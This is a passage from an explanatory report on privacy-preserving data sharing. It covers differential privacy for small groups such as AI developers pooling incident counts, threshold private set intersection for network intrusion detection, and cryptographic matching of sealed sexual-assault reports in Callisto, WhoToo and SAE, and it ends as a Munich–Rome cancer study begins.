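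Government statisticians have the same trouble with large employers. Webb and colleagues give the example of Disneyland Resort, which employs about 36,000 people in Orange County, California. Adding enough noise to hide whether the resort exists would make the county's job figures meaningless. If the noise were only enough to hide one employee, the figures would still reveal the size of the resort's workforce far more precisely than the rounded number the company gives out. Similarly, protecting one incident hides whether a particular failure happened, but not whether the developer had seven failures or none.

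### Remedies designed for small groups

Magrefty proposed two techniques meant to cope with few participants. One turns whole-number entries into yes/no questions and applies randomised response, a survey method in which people sometimes give a false answer at random, so that nobody can hold an answer against them.

For example, each of the five developers could answer whether it had more than two incidents, telling the truth with probability 3/4 and giving the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a developer whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If *y* of *n* developers answer yes, the estimate of the true number is

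(y − n/4) / (1/2)

The method suits SCRAM because each firm can alter its own answer before encrypting it, so nobody else has to see the true answer. For that question, it also protects the developer as a whole with much less noise than the total needed, because a developer can change the number of yes answers by only one, however many incidents it had.

The estimate is still poor for a group of five, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 when the true number is 2. With 1,000 developers, the standard deviation would be about 27, or less than 3% of the group. Each extra question, such as whether a developer had more than five incidents, also weakens the privacy guarantee.

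Magrefty's other technique clusters similar values and reports summary statistics for each cluster, which obscures individual entries while keeping the general shape of the data. It needs several similar values to work. Three firms in the 25-firm run had losses, so any cluster of losses would have contained at most three firms, and a firm could have subtracted its own loss from its cluster's total. The thesis concludes that both techniques balance privacy and usefulness, and that private computation on small datasets is feasible. Its conclusions seem more plausible for the ratings of controls, which all 25 firms supplied, than for the losses.

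In *Beyond Cryptography*, an earlier thesis on the same platform, Pence (2022) had also decided that standard DP wouldn't suit it. Pence studied how to publish counts when there are few contributors and the analysts can tolerate little noise, and developed a new mechanism called deniable privacy, which Pence considered the right balance for SCRAM.

### Repeated releases and collusion

A group that shares incidents would want to publish more than once, and an attacker can compare the releases. Suppose the five developers publish their exact total of 13, a sixth joins, and the group publishes a new total of 17 for the same year. Everyone now knows that the newcomer had four incidents. An attacker can also compare releases from different bodies. Webb and colleagues warn that someone could combine the Bureau of Labor Statistics' tables with one state's separate figures to undo the protection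 of a different state's data. Fifty-four owners each hold part of these data, and each can publish on its own.

Noise makes such comparisons less reliable, but every release uses up some of the protection. Designers therefore set a total ε in advance, called the privacy budget, and divide it among all planned releases. If the developers want eight quarterly totals for a total ε of 1, each can have an ε of 1/8, which makes its noise eight times larger than if it used the whole budget. Publishing the same total again with fresh noise is especially wasteful because readers can average the versions to cancel out much of the noise.

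The budget lasts longer when the group protects individual incidents rather than developers. If each quarterly total counts only that quarter's new incidents, each incident appears in one total, and every total can use the full ε of 1. A developer appears in every quarter, so protecting it uses part of the budget each time. Designers can also use Gaussian DP, a different form of noise and accounting that Webb and colleagues build on. Its privacy losses combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each of eight equal releases needs about 2.8 times as much noise as a single release would, instead of eight times.

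The 25-firm run shows that a single release can use up a privacy budget. Of the 161 numbers it produced, 88 were counts of how many firms gave each control each rating. Each firm raises 22 of those counts by one. Hiding one firm at ε = 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 31 to each count, although no count can be higher than 25.

DP also limits what colluding participants can learn, since its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all the other records. Suppose the four other developers pool their counts to estimate the count of the developer with seven incidents. They had six incidents between them, so if the published total is 14, their estimate is eight. They can be fairly confident that the true number is between 5 and 11 if the noise protects only one incident, but they learn almost nothing if it protects a whole developer.

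If each developer supplies a portion of the noise, the colluders can subtract their own portions as well. To be safe even if all the others collude, each developer would have to add the full amount itself, and the combined noise for five developers would have a standard deviation of about 32 instead of 14. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) studied a related case in which each party has a single yes/no answer and the attacker may know all the other answers and read every message. It proved that under these conditions no protocol, however elaborate, is more accurate than having each party randomise its own answer, as Magrefty's technique does.

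Clark and colleagues suggest that designers could drop the worst-case assumption, because an attacker who knows all but two of the 100 values learns essentially nothing from the noisy average. That is reasonable with 100 firms, because an attacker would need an implausible number of accomplices. With five developers, an attacker among them would need only three accomplices, and it might learn some of the missing numbers through partnerships or staff who move between companies.

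### What a small group could do instead

Coarser bands would have revealed less about each firm's loss in the 25-firm run. If the team had used a single band from $5,000 to $500,000, the firm that lost $300,000 could have concluded only that each of the others lost between $5,000 and $275,000. But then nobody could have distinguished one big loss from several medium ones, a distinction the team relied on for its model. Leaving out the exact total and the losses by control would have protected the firms more, but then nobody could have calculated the average loss or ranked the controls by cost.

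Webb and colleagues offer a more careful version of the same idea. They protect a range around a company's true value, so that an attacker can't easily tell the value from others nearby, and they let the range depend on the company's size. They don't hide whether a company is in the data, which is usually public knowledge. If the five developers wanted to make counts that differ by two hard to tell apart at ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.8, which would leave the total rough but usable. The guarantee is weaker for counts further apart, and a published total could be up to 33 times as likely if a developer had seven incidents as if it had none.

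Other methods give larger companies weaker guarantees. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) tested mechanisms for skewed data of this kind on simulated US business records covering 323,402 workplaces in 1,095 groups, or almost 300 per group on average. Webb and colleagues object that such unequal protection is hard to defend as policy. The problem would be worse among AI developers, because the developer with the most incidents would get the least protection and so have the strongest reason to underreport.

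**Longer periods** would reduce the relative size of the noise that protects one incident, but not of the noise that protects a developer. If the five developers published a total for two years, they would have about 26 incidents, and the noise that protects one incident would be half as large relative to the total. But each developer could also have twice as many incidents, so the cap would have to rise to 20, and the noise that protects a developer would double along with the total. The group would use less of its privacy budget by publishing less often, but its members would wait up to two years for a count that might have warned them of a growing problem.

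**More members** would do the most for accuracy. At the same average, about 55 developers would reduce the error to a tenth of the total while protecting each developer. Reaching that level with losses capped at $5 million, and with the average loss of the 25-firm run, would take about 3,000 firms. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a group of 55 would probably have to include companies that only use them, whose incidents may differ in kind. Reynolds and colleagues faced the same choice and kept to one sector, accepting fewer incidents so that they could assume all the firms faced similar threats.

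**Protecting incidents but not developers** is the only one of these options that gives five developers a fairly accurate total with a formal guarantee. It would help a developer worried about a lawsuit over one event, because the published total wouldn't do much to confirm that event, but it would be little help to one worried about a reputation for frequent failures, since rivals could still estimate its record.

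Even this protection covers only simple questions. In SCRAM, one incident can add to seven counts: the number of incidents, the number in a loss band, and the number of failures for each of five controls. Protecting an incident across all seven at ε = 1 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to each count, but the 25 firms had only four incidents. The group would have to limit itself to one or two questions.

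Noise also can't prevent harm that comes from an accurate result about the whole group. Clark and colleagues point out that if none of the 100 firms had updated any systems, readers of the noisy average could still conclude that almost none had. Every firm in the industry would look bad, including those that hadn't taken part. Firms may also fear that such figures will become evidence for regulating them. DP guarantees only that one contributor's data make little difference to the result, which would still be true here. Clark and colleagues suggest asking instead how many firms have updated more than half their systems, because even if the answer were none, any single firm could still claim to have reached 49%.

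## Finding shared attackers with private set intersection

A group of firms can use SCRAM's totals to learn what attacks have cost them, but not to recognise an attack under way. For that, defenders need to know whether others have seen the same activity. Suppose a university's security team notices that an unfamiliar IP address has connected to a few of its machines. This means little on its own, because every network gets stray connections all day. If two other universities saw the same address in the same hour, someone is probably working through a list of targets. Defenders need to find this out quickly. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day, and over 40% within an hour.

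### Why a list of indicators exposes its owner

The simplest way to find shared attackers is to send round a list of suspicious addresses, but the list also reveals information about the sender. MISP Project's *SACTI* (2022) explains that an organisation's sightings, its records of which indicators it has detected, can show attackers what it fails to detect or is especially vulnerable to. If a bank's list covers every current strain of ransomware except one, an attacker might guess that the bank can't detect it.

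Raw network logs reveal even more. They can show which services outsiders can reach and how internal systems communicate (Vasanthakumari, 2026, *Privacy Preserving Collaborative Attack Campaign Detection*). IP addresses also count as personal data under European, Canadian and Californian law. *Private Matching of IoC and Network Data* points out that companies selling security monitoring have a commercial reason for secrecy too, since they spend money gathering indicators and their business depends on them.

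Exchanging hashes of the addresses and looking for matches would not keep the lists private. Although a hash can't be run backwards, the common IPv4 format has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. A modern graphics card can hash all of them in a few seconds, and the recipient can then look up every entry on the sender's list. Mixing a shared secret key into the hash would keep outsiders from doing this, but every participant would have the key and could run the same search on the others' lists.

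The fix is to use a key that the person guessing doesn't have, with a tool called an oblivious pseudorandom function. One firm has an address *x*, another holds a secret key *K*, and H is a hash that turns an address into a number for the arithmetic below.

1. The first firm picks a random number *r* and sends a = H(x)^r.
2. The second firm returns b = a^K.
3. The first firm computes b^(1/r), which equals H(x)^K, and hashes it together with *x* to get the final value.

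As a small example, let H(x) = 4, r = 5 and K = 3, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The first firm sends 4⁵ = 12 and gets back 12³ = 3. To undo the 5, it raises 3 to the power 9, because exponents repeat every 11 here and 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The result is 18, the same as 4³. The second firm saw only the 12, which a different address with a different *r* could also have produced. The first firm has 18 but, with numbers of realistic size, can't work out *K*.

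To compare lists, the second firm applies the function to its own addresses and sends the results. The first firm gets the values for its addresses through the exchange above and looks for matches. The other values look random to it, and it can't try all 4.3 billion addresses because each try needs the second firm's help. Several firms can also each hold a key. The first firm then multiplies their replies to get H(x) raised to the sum of the keys, which none of them knows.

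### Requiring several sightings

Private set intersection (PSI) among many parties normally finds only the items on every list, so it would reveal an attacker only if they had targeted every participant. Threshold PSI reveals an item if at least *t* of the *N* parties hold it. Vasanthakumari suggests choosing *t* according to the type of evidence. A data pattern from a known exploit may be worth reporting after one or two sightings, whereas a routine scan of an open port means more if many organisations saw it.

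Canadian universities and research institutions already use a threshold to find shared attackers, but without the privacy protection. CANARIE, which runs the network that connects them, collects connection logs from 106 institutions. *An Approach for Detecting Multi-Institution Attacks* (Zabarah, Naman and colleagues) describes Soteria, the system that analyses these logs. Soteria treats any outside address that contacts three or more institutions as an attacker, and it predicted 95% of such addresses in the paper's tests. That figure doesn't show that the addresses were hostile, because a research project surveying the whole internet would also meet the definition.

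The institutions send CANARIE their logs in plaintext, so CANARIE is a data steward that sees every connection in order to find a few suspicious ones. Arpaci and colleagues designed their protocol to apply the same rule without showing anyone the logs. They presented it at the networking conference NSDI in May 2026.

### How the over-threshold protocol works

The protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing, which here requires *t* shares to recover a secret. Everybody knows the secret is always zero, so the useful information is whether a set of *t* shares combines to give zero.

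Take t = 2. The participants use a keyed hash to turn each address into a number *c*, which defines the line y = c × x. Participant number *i* submits the height of that line at x = i. If two participants hold the same address, their points lie on the same line through the origin, so a line drawn through them crosses the vertical axis at zero. Points from different addresses almost never do this. For larger thresholds, the participants use a curve with more coefficients:

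P(x) = c₁x + c₂x² + … + c_(t−1)x^(t−1)

It takes *t* points to fix such a curve. A run then has five steps:

1. The participants announce how many addresses they have. Call the largest number *M*.
2. Each participant computes its share for each of its addresses.
3. It arranges the shares in 20 tables, each with t × M bins. A keyed hash of the address determines the bin. If two addresses land in the same bin, a keyed ordering decides which one stays. The participant fills empty bins with random numbers and sends the tables to an aggregator.
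4. For every combination of *t* participants, the aggregator goes through the tables bin by bin and checks whether the shares give zero.
5. It tells the participants involved which positions matched, and they look up the addresses they had put there.

Here is one bin for five organisations with t = 2, using arithmetic modulo 101. Address A has c = 17 and address B has c = 30.

| Organisation | Contents of the bin | Number the aggregator sees |
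|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address A | 17 |
| 2 | Random filler | 88 |
| 3 | Address B | 90 |
| 4 | Address A | 68 |
| 5 | Random filler | 52 |

For organisations 1 and 4, the line crosses the axis at (4 × 17 − 1 × 68) / 3 = 0, so they hold the same address. For organisations 1 and 3, the result is 31, and the other eight pairs also give nonzero results. The aggregator learns that organisations 1 and 4 share an address but not which one, and it can't tell organisation 3's unmatched address from filler.

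The aggregator uses the bins to determine which shares to compare. Arpaci and colleagues could have more simply labelled each share with a keyed hash of its address, but the aggregator would then have seen how much any two lists overlapped, even below the threshold.

A match disappears from a table if another address takes its place in any participant's copy. Let *p* be an address's position in the ordering, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The address survives in one participant's table with a probability of at least about e^(−p/t), and in all *t* participants' tables with a probability of at least about e^(−p). Averaged over all positions, the chance of missing a match is at most 1/e, or 37%, per table. With 28 independent tables, the chance of missing it in all of them is below one in a trillion. The researchers reduced the number of tables to 20 by reversing the ordering in every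 other table, which favours addresses that were likely to be displaced in the previous one, and by making a second attempt to place displaced addresses in empty bins.

### What the matching costs

The aggregator tries all C(N,t) combinations of *t* participants chosen from the *N*. For each combination, it tests a number of bins proportional to t × M, and each test takes about *t* steps. The total number of steps is therefore O(t²M·C(N,t)), where the O means that the formula omits constant factors such as the 20 tables.

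With N = 5 and t = 2, there are 10 pairs and the formula gives 4 × M × 10 = 40M. If each organisation has 100,000 addresses, that is 4 million steps per table, or 80 million in all. The bins reduce the aggregator's comparisons from 100 billion to 40 million, because without them it would have to compare every share with every share from every other organisation.

Doubling the length of the lists only doubles the computation, but having more participants can require much more computation if the threshold is near half their number. Thirty-three institutions form 5,456 groups of three but more than a billion groups of 16. Five AI developers form at most 10 groups of any one size, so computing power wouldn't be an obstacle.

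### Who holds the key

The protocol comes in two deployments, which differ in how the participants get their shares.

**The non-interactive deployment** gives all participants the same secret key and keeps it from the aggregator. Each participant computes its own shares and sends its tables in one message. This keeps the lists private only if no participant colludes with the aggregator. With the key from even one participant, the aggregator could compute the shares for all 4.3 billion addresses and read everybody's list. Arpaci and colleagues recommend this version where a neutral body such as CANARIE can act as aggregator.

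**The collusion-safe deployment** divides the key among several key holders, who may be participants themselves. Participants get their shares through blinded exchanges like the one with the 12 and the 18, so no participant has the whole key. The lists stay private as long as at least one key holder doesn't collude with the aggregator. A group without a neutral third party can therefore let one of its own members be the aggregator. However, this deployment needs five rounds of messages, and creating the shares takes about ten times as long.

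Both deployments assume that everyone is semi-honest, not malicious.

### A week of Canadian logs

To test the protocol, the researchers took logs that 54 institutions had sent to CANARIE between 1 and 8 November 2023. CANARIE was receiving about 8 billion log entries a day. For each hour, the researchers listed the outside addresses that had contacted each institution, then looked for addresses that appeared on at least three of that hour's lists.

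On average, 33 institutions had addresses to compare, and the longest list had 144,045. Matching them took an average of 170 seconds on a server with 80 processor cores. The slowest hour's data, from 40 institutions with up to 220,011 addresses, took 438 seconds. These times exclude creating the shares, but they fit comfortably into an hourly schedule. The researchers estimated that the best earlier protocol would have needed several days to process an average hour's data.

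The test shows that the method is fast enough for real logs. Nobody has deployed it, and CANARIE still receives the logs in plaintext. Vasanthakumari simulated a different threshold protocol, which uses homomorphic encryption, on made-up data with only eight processor cores. At best, it took about half an hour for ten organisations with 100,000 addresses each. That protocol can also report addresses that didn't reach the threshold, which could lead an organisation to block legitimate users.

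### Counting sightings with SACTI

A group often already knows about an indicator and wants to know how widespread it is. Many organisations exchange indicators on MISP, an open-source threat-sharing platform, but hesitate to say which ones they have seen. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed SACTI to add up their sightings and publish only the total on MISP.

A total can still expose a member if everyone knows that only one organisation suffered a particular attack. SACTI therefore withholds the total unless enough members have reported at least one sighting. To check this without seeing the counts, each member writes its count, from 0 to 127, as seven binary digits and secret-shares each digit. The product

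(1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × … × (1 − b₇)

is 1 if the count is zero and 0 otherwise. The members compute it on the shares and add up the results, which gives the number of members with nothing to report. They also check that every digit satisfies b × (1 − b) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1.

SACTI is a research demonstrator, and TNO has tested it only by simulating all participants on one machine. MISP Project calls the running times realistic for 100 participants and 10,000 indicators, but TNO could not properly simulate hundreds of participants. SACTI's key management system is also unsuitable for real operations.

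### Tune Insight's encrypted statistics

The Swiss company Tune Insight built a more general system with armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. Each organisation keeps its records in its own copy of MISP, where software encrypts local results under a joint key and combines them with the other organisations' results. Only the person who asked the question can decrypt the answer, such as a chart of how many incidents each type of malware caused. Even if all the other organisations collude, they can learn only what the answer reveals about an organisation's records.

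Reading records directly from MISP avoids SCRAM's hand-filled spreadsheets, but the organisations must use the same names for the same malware. The researchers demonstrated the chart on synthetic data. They also trained a model on public MISP records to predict how serious a threat was, and it was right 96% of the time with or without encryption. However, one of its most informative inputs was whether an analyst had finished examining the event, so the model relied partly on people having already read the reports.

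Tune Insight's technology has since reached pilots. CyberPeace Institute's *A private knowledge discovery platform for non-governmental organizations* describes one that uses PSI to compare indicators across five NGOs. Each NGO learns which of its indicators matched, but not which NGO they matched with. The institute can see the matches and contact the NGOs as a trusted broker. Startupticker's *an alliance to strengthen collective cyber resilience* reports that armasuisse is also testing the company's threat-sharing software with University Hospital Zürich and other health organisations. Neither source gives results.

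### Matching reports by their tags in PriVeil

PriVeil comes closer to comparing incident reports. Its reports contain a short description, a severity, a date and tags, which are keywords for the threat. One component, Square, matches encrypted reports that describe similar threats. The organisations that submitted them then move to another component, Circle, which Simão built and tested in *PriVeil Circle*.

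In Circle, the organisations compare their tags in pairs, because a match between two of them is useful even if no other organisation has the same tag. Each pair combines two secret keys and jointly encrypts both lists of tags, so that equal tags produce equal results. Neither organisation knows the combined key. Both add random tags to hide how many real ones they have. Either can leave before the next comparison. An organisation that finds several tags in common with another can decide whether to share more information with it.

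Simão tested Circle with real security reports from NAV, Portugal's air traffic control company. A comparison took 51 seconds for two participants with up to 10 tags each, and 32 minutes for ten participants with up to 50 tags. A single comparison of 50 tags took about as long as the NSDI protocol took to match an average hour of Canadian logs. The two tests used very different hardware, and Circle also relied on general-purpose MPC software, while Arpaci and colleagues designed their protocol for one task. Simão tested only a prototype that didn't yet encrypt the connections between participants during a comparison, and nobody had joined Square and Circle into a working system.

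### Near misses and renamed attacks

Because PSI matches only identical items, it misses an attack that one organisation tags "phishing" and another tags "fake login page". It also misses an attacker who uses a new address for each target. *Private Matching of IoC and Network Data* presents protocols for indicators with several attributes, but each attribute still has to match exactly. Agreed names and codes would help with known threats, although somebody has to read each report to choose the right code. Matching AI failures would be harder because most have no equivalent of an IP address.

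### Using invented entries to probe other lists

A participant can enter an address it has never seen, to find out whether others have. If t = 2 and the false entry matches, at least one other participant holds that address. With a higher threshold, the participant needs accomplices. If t = 3, two colluding participants can both enter the address and learn whether anyone else has it. An attacker inside the group could use this to check whether others had noticed its servers.

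Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that protocols built to withstand malicious participants don't prevent this either. Limiting list sizes slows anyone trying to probe every address. At 144,045 guesses per run, covering all IPv4 addresses would take almost 30,000 runs, or more than three years of hourly matching. But checking a few dozen chosen addresses takes one run, and those addresses would hardly stand out among thousands of real entries.

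False entries can also defeat SACTI's minimum. Suppose SACTI reveals a total only when at least three members report seeing an indicator, and only one member has seen it. Two others could collude by each entering a false count of 1, then subtract 2 from the total to get the real count. False entries can cause false alarms as well. If two institutions have seen a harmless address, a third can bring it to a threshold of three by falsely claiming to have seen it.

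### After a match

A matching address shows that several organisations had contact with the same machine, but not whether the attacker got in, what they took or how anyone stopped them. Soteria uses its plaintext logs to rank attacks by how many connections an address made and how many machines it reached, whereas the aggregator in the private NSDI protocol learns only which institutions share an item.

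The private version also doesn't warn institutions that the attacker has yet to reach. Soteria predicts an attacker's next targets, and Zabarah and colleagues found that it could alert 97% of them before the attacker first connected. In the NSDI protocol, an institution learns only about addresses already on its own list. *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Guan, van Assen and Erkin, 2024) offers an extension that reveals every item over the threshold to all participants, including those that don't hold it. Arpaci and colleagues instead expect the affected institutions to post the addresses on MISP, where the others can read them.

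Either way, the others get an address to block but no account of the attack. They learn what happened only if someone who was attacked agrees to explain it. The CyberPeace Institute plans to arrange those conversations itself, while PriVeil leaves them to the organisations. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual misconduct, uses the match to release a report that the user wrote and sealed beforehand.

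## How Callisto keeps reports sealed until a second one matches

Callisto, an American non-profit, uses private matching to connect survivors of sexual assault at universities. A survivor names the person who harmed them, and the entry stays encrypted until another survivor names the same person.

Callisto keeps each report sealed until a second one matches so that people don't have to accuse someone alone. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) say in *Callisto* that fewer than 10% of students who are assaulted report it to any authority, and that those who do wait 11 months on average. The first person to accuse someone risks more retaliation and disbelief than later accusers do. In Callisto's survey of more than 200 survivors, most thought reporting was worthwhile only if they knew of another victim. If repeat offenders commit about 90% of assaults at universities and average six each, there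 often is another victim. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) trace those figures to a 2002 study.

### The first version relied on trust

Callisto launched on campuses in 2015. A student could write a report and send it to the university's Title IX office, which handles complaints under the federal law on sex discrimination in education. The student could instead leave it with Callisto, which would send it only if someone else named the same person. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues classify this version as a single trusted party, so students had to rely on Callisto to resist pressure from powerful people they accused.

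Thirteen universities with over 100,000 students used Callisto. According to Arun and colleagues, survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times more likely to report than those who didn't, and the average delay in reporting fell from 11 months to four. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* says six times rather than five. But people who look for a reporting site are probably more inclined to report anyway, and users could report without waiting for a match, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect of matching.

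Callisto ended its partnerships with universities in 2019. In Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, says that Title IX offices lacked the money and, in her opinion, didn't want to find serial offenders, because doing so leads to lawsuits and bad publicity.

### Hiding a key on a line

By then, Rajan and colleagues had designed a version in which Callisto's own staff can't open the reports. It works like this:

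1. The survivor enters the report and an identifier of the accused, such as a phone number, email address or social media page.
2. The survivor's browser disguises the identifier and sends it to two key servers. Their replies let the browser compute a long, random-looking value, much as the firms in the previous section did with IP addresses. The servers don't learn the identifier, and the same identifier always gives the same value.
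3. From this value, the browser derives a match tag and a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a key.
4. The browser calculates one point on the line. Its horizontal position comes from the survivor's user ID, so two survivors get different points.
5. The browser encrypts the report with a fresh random key, then encrypts that fresh key with the key from the line. It locks the result and the point in a further layer of encryption, which only a counsellor can remove. The counsellor is a lawyer from outside Callisto.
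6. A database stores everything and looks for equal tags. When it finds two, Callisto assigns each survivor a counsellor, who uses the two points to recover the line and its key.

Suppose the identifier gives the line y = 5x + 12, so the key is 12. One survivor's horizontal position is 2, and their report stores the point (2, 22). That point alone fits any key. With a slope of 11 the key would be 0, and with a slope of 1 it would be 20. Another survivor, whose position is 7, names the same person and stores (7, 47). Now the counsellor can calculate

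slope = (47 − 22) / (7 − 2) = 5

key = 22 − 5 × 2 = 12

The real scheme uses finite-field arithmetic, keeping only remainders after division by a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶, so that every key remains possible when only one point is known. With ordinary whole numbers, the point (2, 22) would reveal that the key is even, because 22 minus twice any whole-number slope is even.

The line protects only the key to the report, so the report itself can be any length. A survivor who files twice about the same person from one account produces the same point both times, so the second report doesn't help reveal the line. Rajan and colleagues could have required three or more reports by using a curve instead of a line, but they chose two for everyone because they thought it unreasonable to ask someone in distress to pick a number.

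### Lawyers, key servers and false accounts

The design also accounts for subpoenas. If a Callisto employee had a key that opened the reports, a court could order the employee to use it. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave those keys only to outside lawyers, and they expect attorney-client privilege to protect what the lawyers read. Cryptography protects the reports until they match, after which their protection is mainly legal. Callisto's director of counselling, who assigns the cases, can see only the survivor's state, the type of misconduct and the industry of the accused.

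Phone numbers and email addresses are easy to guess, so the key servers limit how many requests they answer. Each server holds half of a secret and has a different administrator. Someone who stole both halves could test every likely phone number and email address against the database.

The two-report rule also has a gap, because anyone with a user account can submit a name to the key servers and derive its line. A counsellor with an account and a copy of the database could guess a name and open a report about that person without waiting for a second one.

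Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019), in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, describe three other attacks:

- A user can make up a second user ID and file again about the same person, which opens a real survivor's report to a counsellor too early.
- A user working with whoever runs the database can obtain a person's match tag and count the reports that carry it.
- A key server sees when each user files. Arun and colleagues point out that if an assailant gained access to it and saw that someone they had just assaulted had filed a report, they could guess what it was about.

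### WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows

Kuykendall and colleagues designed the WhoToo protocol to prevent these attacks. They compare the task to handling sealed envelopes, each with the accused person's name on the outside and the accuser's name inside. A trusted clerk sorts the envelopes into piles by the name on the outside and opens a pile once it contains, say, three. WhoToo replaces the clerk with a group of servers and hides the name on the outside too. As long as no more than an agreed minority of the servers are corrupt, nobody learns who has been accused, or how often, before a pile has enough envelopes to be opened.

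Accusers register under their real names and sign each accusation with a group signature, which proves that a registered user signed it without revealing which one. Once there are enough accusations, the servers can jointly trace the signatures, so someone who made a false accusation can't stay anonymous.

The accuser's own device turns the accused person's name into a number and sends the servers only encrypted and secret-shared forms of it. To count accusations without seeing names, the servers store these hidden numbers as the roots of an encrypted polynomial. If person 1 has two accusations and person 2 has one, the polynomial and its derivative are

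F(x) = (x − 1)²(x − 2)

F′(x) = (x − 1)(3x − 5)

The derivative is zero at 1 but not at 2, which shows that only person 1 has at least two accusations. It is also zero at 5/3, which matches no accusation, so the servers first multiply F by a random polynomial to make such false matches extremely unlikely. They do all of this under encryption and learn only whether the latest accusation brings the total against that person to the threshold.

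The servers must also compare each new accusation with every earlier one, so the thousandth takes 999 comparisons. Kuykendall and colleagues expected WhoToo to be fast enough for real use, but they hadn't built it or measured its speed.

Arun and colleagues' Secure Allegation Escrows (SAE), published in 2020, avoids the growing workload. It splits the key to each report among several independent organisations, and a majority of them must cooperate to open it. Each reporter also chooses how many matching reports, including their own, are needed before theirs opens. A reporter might choose two when accusing a fellow student and ten when accusing a head of government. If three people accuse the same person with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, all three reports stay sealed. If a fourth person then files with a threshold of 3, all the reports open except the one with a threshold of 5.

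An assailant could use this choice to spy on the system. They could file a fake report about themselves with a threshold of 20, confident that it would never open, and learn through one corrupt organisation whether it matched anything. SAE therefore lets the organisations compare only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. If the fake report matches a real one, the two open together and the authorities see the assailant's real name.

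Arun and colleagues tested a prototype with three to nine servers around the world and a million simulated earlier reports. Registering took tens of seconds, and the servers could process at most a few reports a minute. That is slow for most software but probably fast enough here, because people rarely file reports.

Rajan and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of SAE, mainly on human grounds. They argued that people find it hard to trust a collective because it is unclear who is accountable. They also worried that the authority registering users would learn who was likely to report something. To address this, Arun and colleagues propose registering everyone in advance, for example when they join a company. The employer or another institution would then have to set this up before anyone needs it.

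### What happens after a match

Callisto's current service, Callisto Vault, is open to anyone in the US with a university email address. To enter the matching system, according to Callisto, a survivor gives only the state where the incident happened, an identifier for the offender and their own contact details. The full account goes into a separate Incident Log, which only the survivor can read. A match in Vault therefore releases little more than a way to contact the survivor, whereas the 2018 method can release a report of any length.

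A counsellor reviews each match before anyone hears about it. This matters because Arrieta and Crivellini Eger found that assailants often enter their own social media accounts, and the software can't tell their entries from survivors' because both produce valid points on the line. The counsellor then contacts each survivor separately and explains the options, and either can decline to go further. Callisto's *Experienced Trauma-Informed Attorneys to Help Campus Survivors of Repeat Sex Offenders* (2022), an advertisement for volunteer lawyers, estimates about five hours of work per case. Cryptography controls when someone can open an entry, but a person still has to read it, judge whether it is genuine and work out what to do.

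*Tika*, a New Zealand service that was due to launch in September 2026, includes a law firm. In *This Could Change The Way Victims Get Justice*, Farrier (2026) explains that Tika's software looks for people who have named the same offender, and its lawyers then assess their cases for free.

Funding such a service can be harder than building it. In September 2024, Callisto stopped accepting new accounts and announced that it would probably close unless it raised $1 million, enough to run for a year. Donations, including $200,000 from the funder Arnold Ventures, kept it open, according to Callisto's *Perpetrators (Not Victims) Should Be Scared*. Callisto was still running in October 2026, when the economist Jennifer Doleac described it in *A Terrible Human Problem*.

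### The report that never finds a match

Many reports will stay sealed, even when the offender has harmed several people. Suppose someone has assaulted six students, each of whom has a 10% chance of using Callisto, independently of the others. If one of them files a report, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the other five does too. If each student has a 1% chance of using it, that drops to 5%.

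Two reports about the same person can fail to match if they use different identifiers. Suppose the second survivor in the earlier example knew only the offender's phone number, while the first had entered an email address. The phone number might give the line y = 3x + 40, so the second report would store (7, 61). The tags would differ, so the database would find no match. If a counsellor calculated a key from the two points anyway, they would get 6.4, which opens neither report. Callisto reduces this risk by accepting about a dozen kinds of identifier and asking survivors to enter every one they know.

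In Vault, the Incident Log can help a victim even if no second report matches, because it keeps a time-stamped account of what happened. Doleac (2026), in *A Terrible Human Problem*, notes that many victims wait months or years before going to the authorities, and such an account preserves details they might forget. An unmatched entry in the matching system contains no account of the incident and may never lead to anything. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger argue that the system also deters assailants when there is no match, but this would be hard to measure.

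Survivors can update their Callisto entries at any time. SAE is stricter about changes, because an assailant who could withdraw a fake report would also erase the evidence of having filed it. Under SAE, someone who asked for five matching reports and has waited for years may be unable to lower the number to two. Sealed reports also depend on the organisation that stores them. During its funding crisis, Callisto said that if it had to dissolve, it would delete its data after giving survivors time to download their Incident Logs.

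Waiting for a second report suits cases where speaking up alone is dangerous and a second accusation makes the first more credible. It works badly when one report is enough to prevent harm. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles, another crew narrowly missed the same mountain. Under a two-report rule, a report from that crew would have stayed sealed at least until the crash, which was the next event that could have matched it.

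## A cancer study by Munich and Rome using secure multiparty computation

A Callisto report becomes useful once there is one other matching report, but doctors judging a treatment for a rare cancer need dozens of cases, usually from more than one hospital. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) describes how hospitals in Munich and Rome analysed their patients' data together without showing each other the records. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first international clinical study to use MPC.

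Each hospital contributed 24 patients whose cancer had spread to an adrenal gland. Surgeons usually remove these tumours, so few patients have radiotherapy. These 48 were treated with radiotherapy machines that take magnetic resonance images during treatment, so that doctors can adjust the beam when the tumour moves. Only some centres own such a machine.

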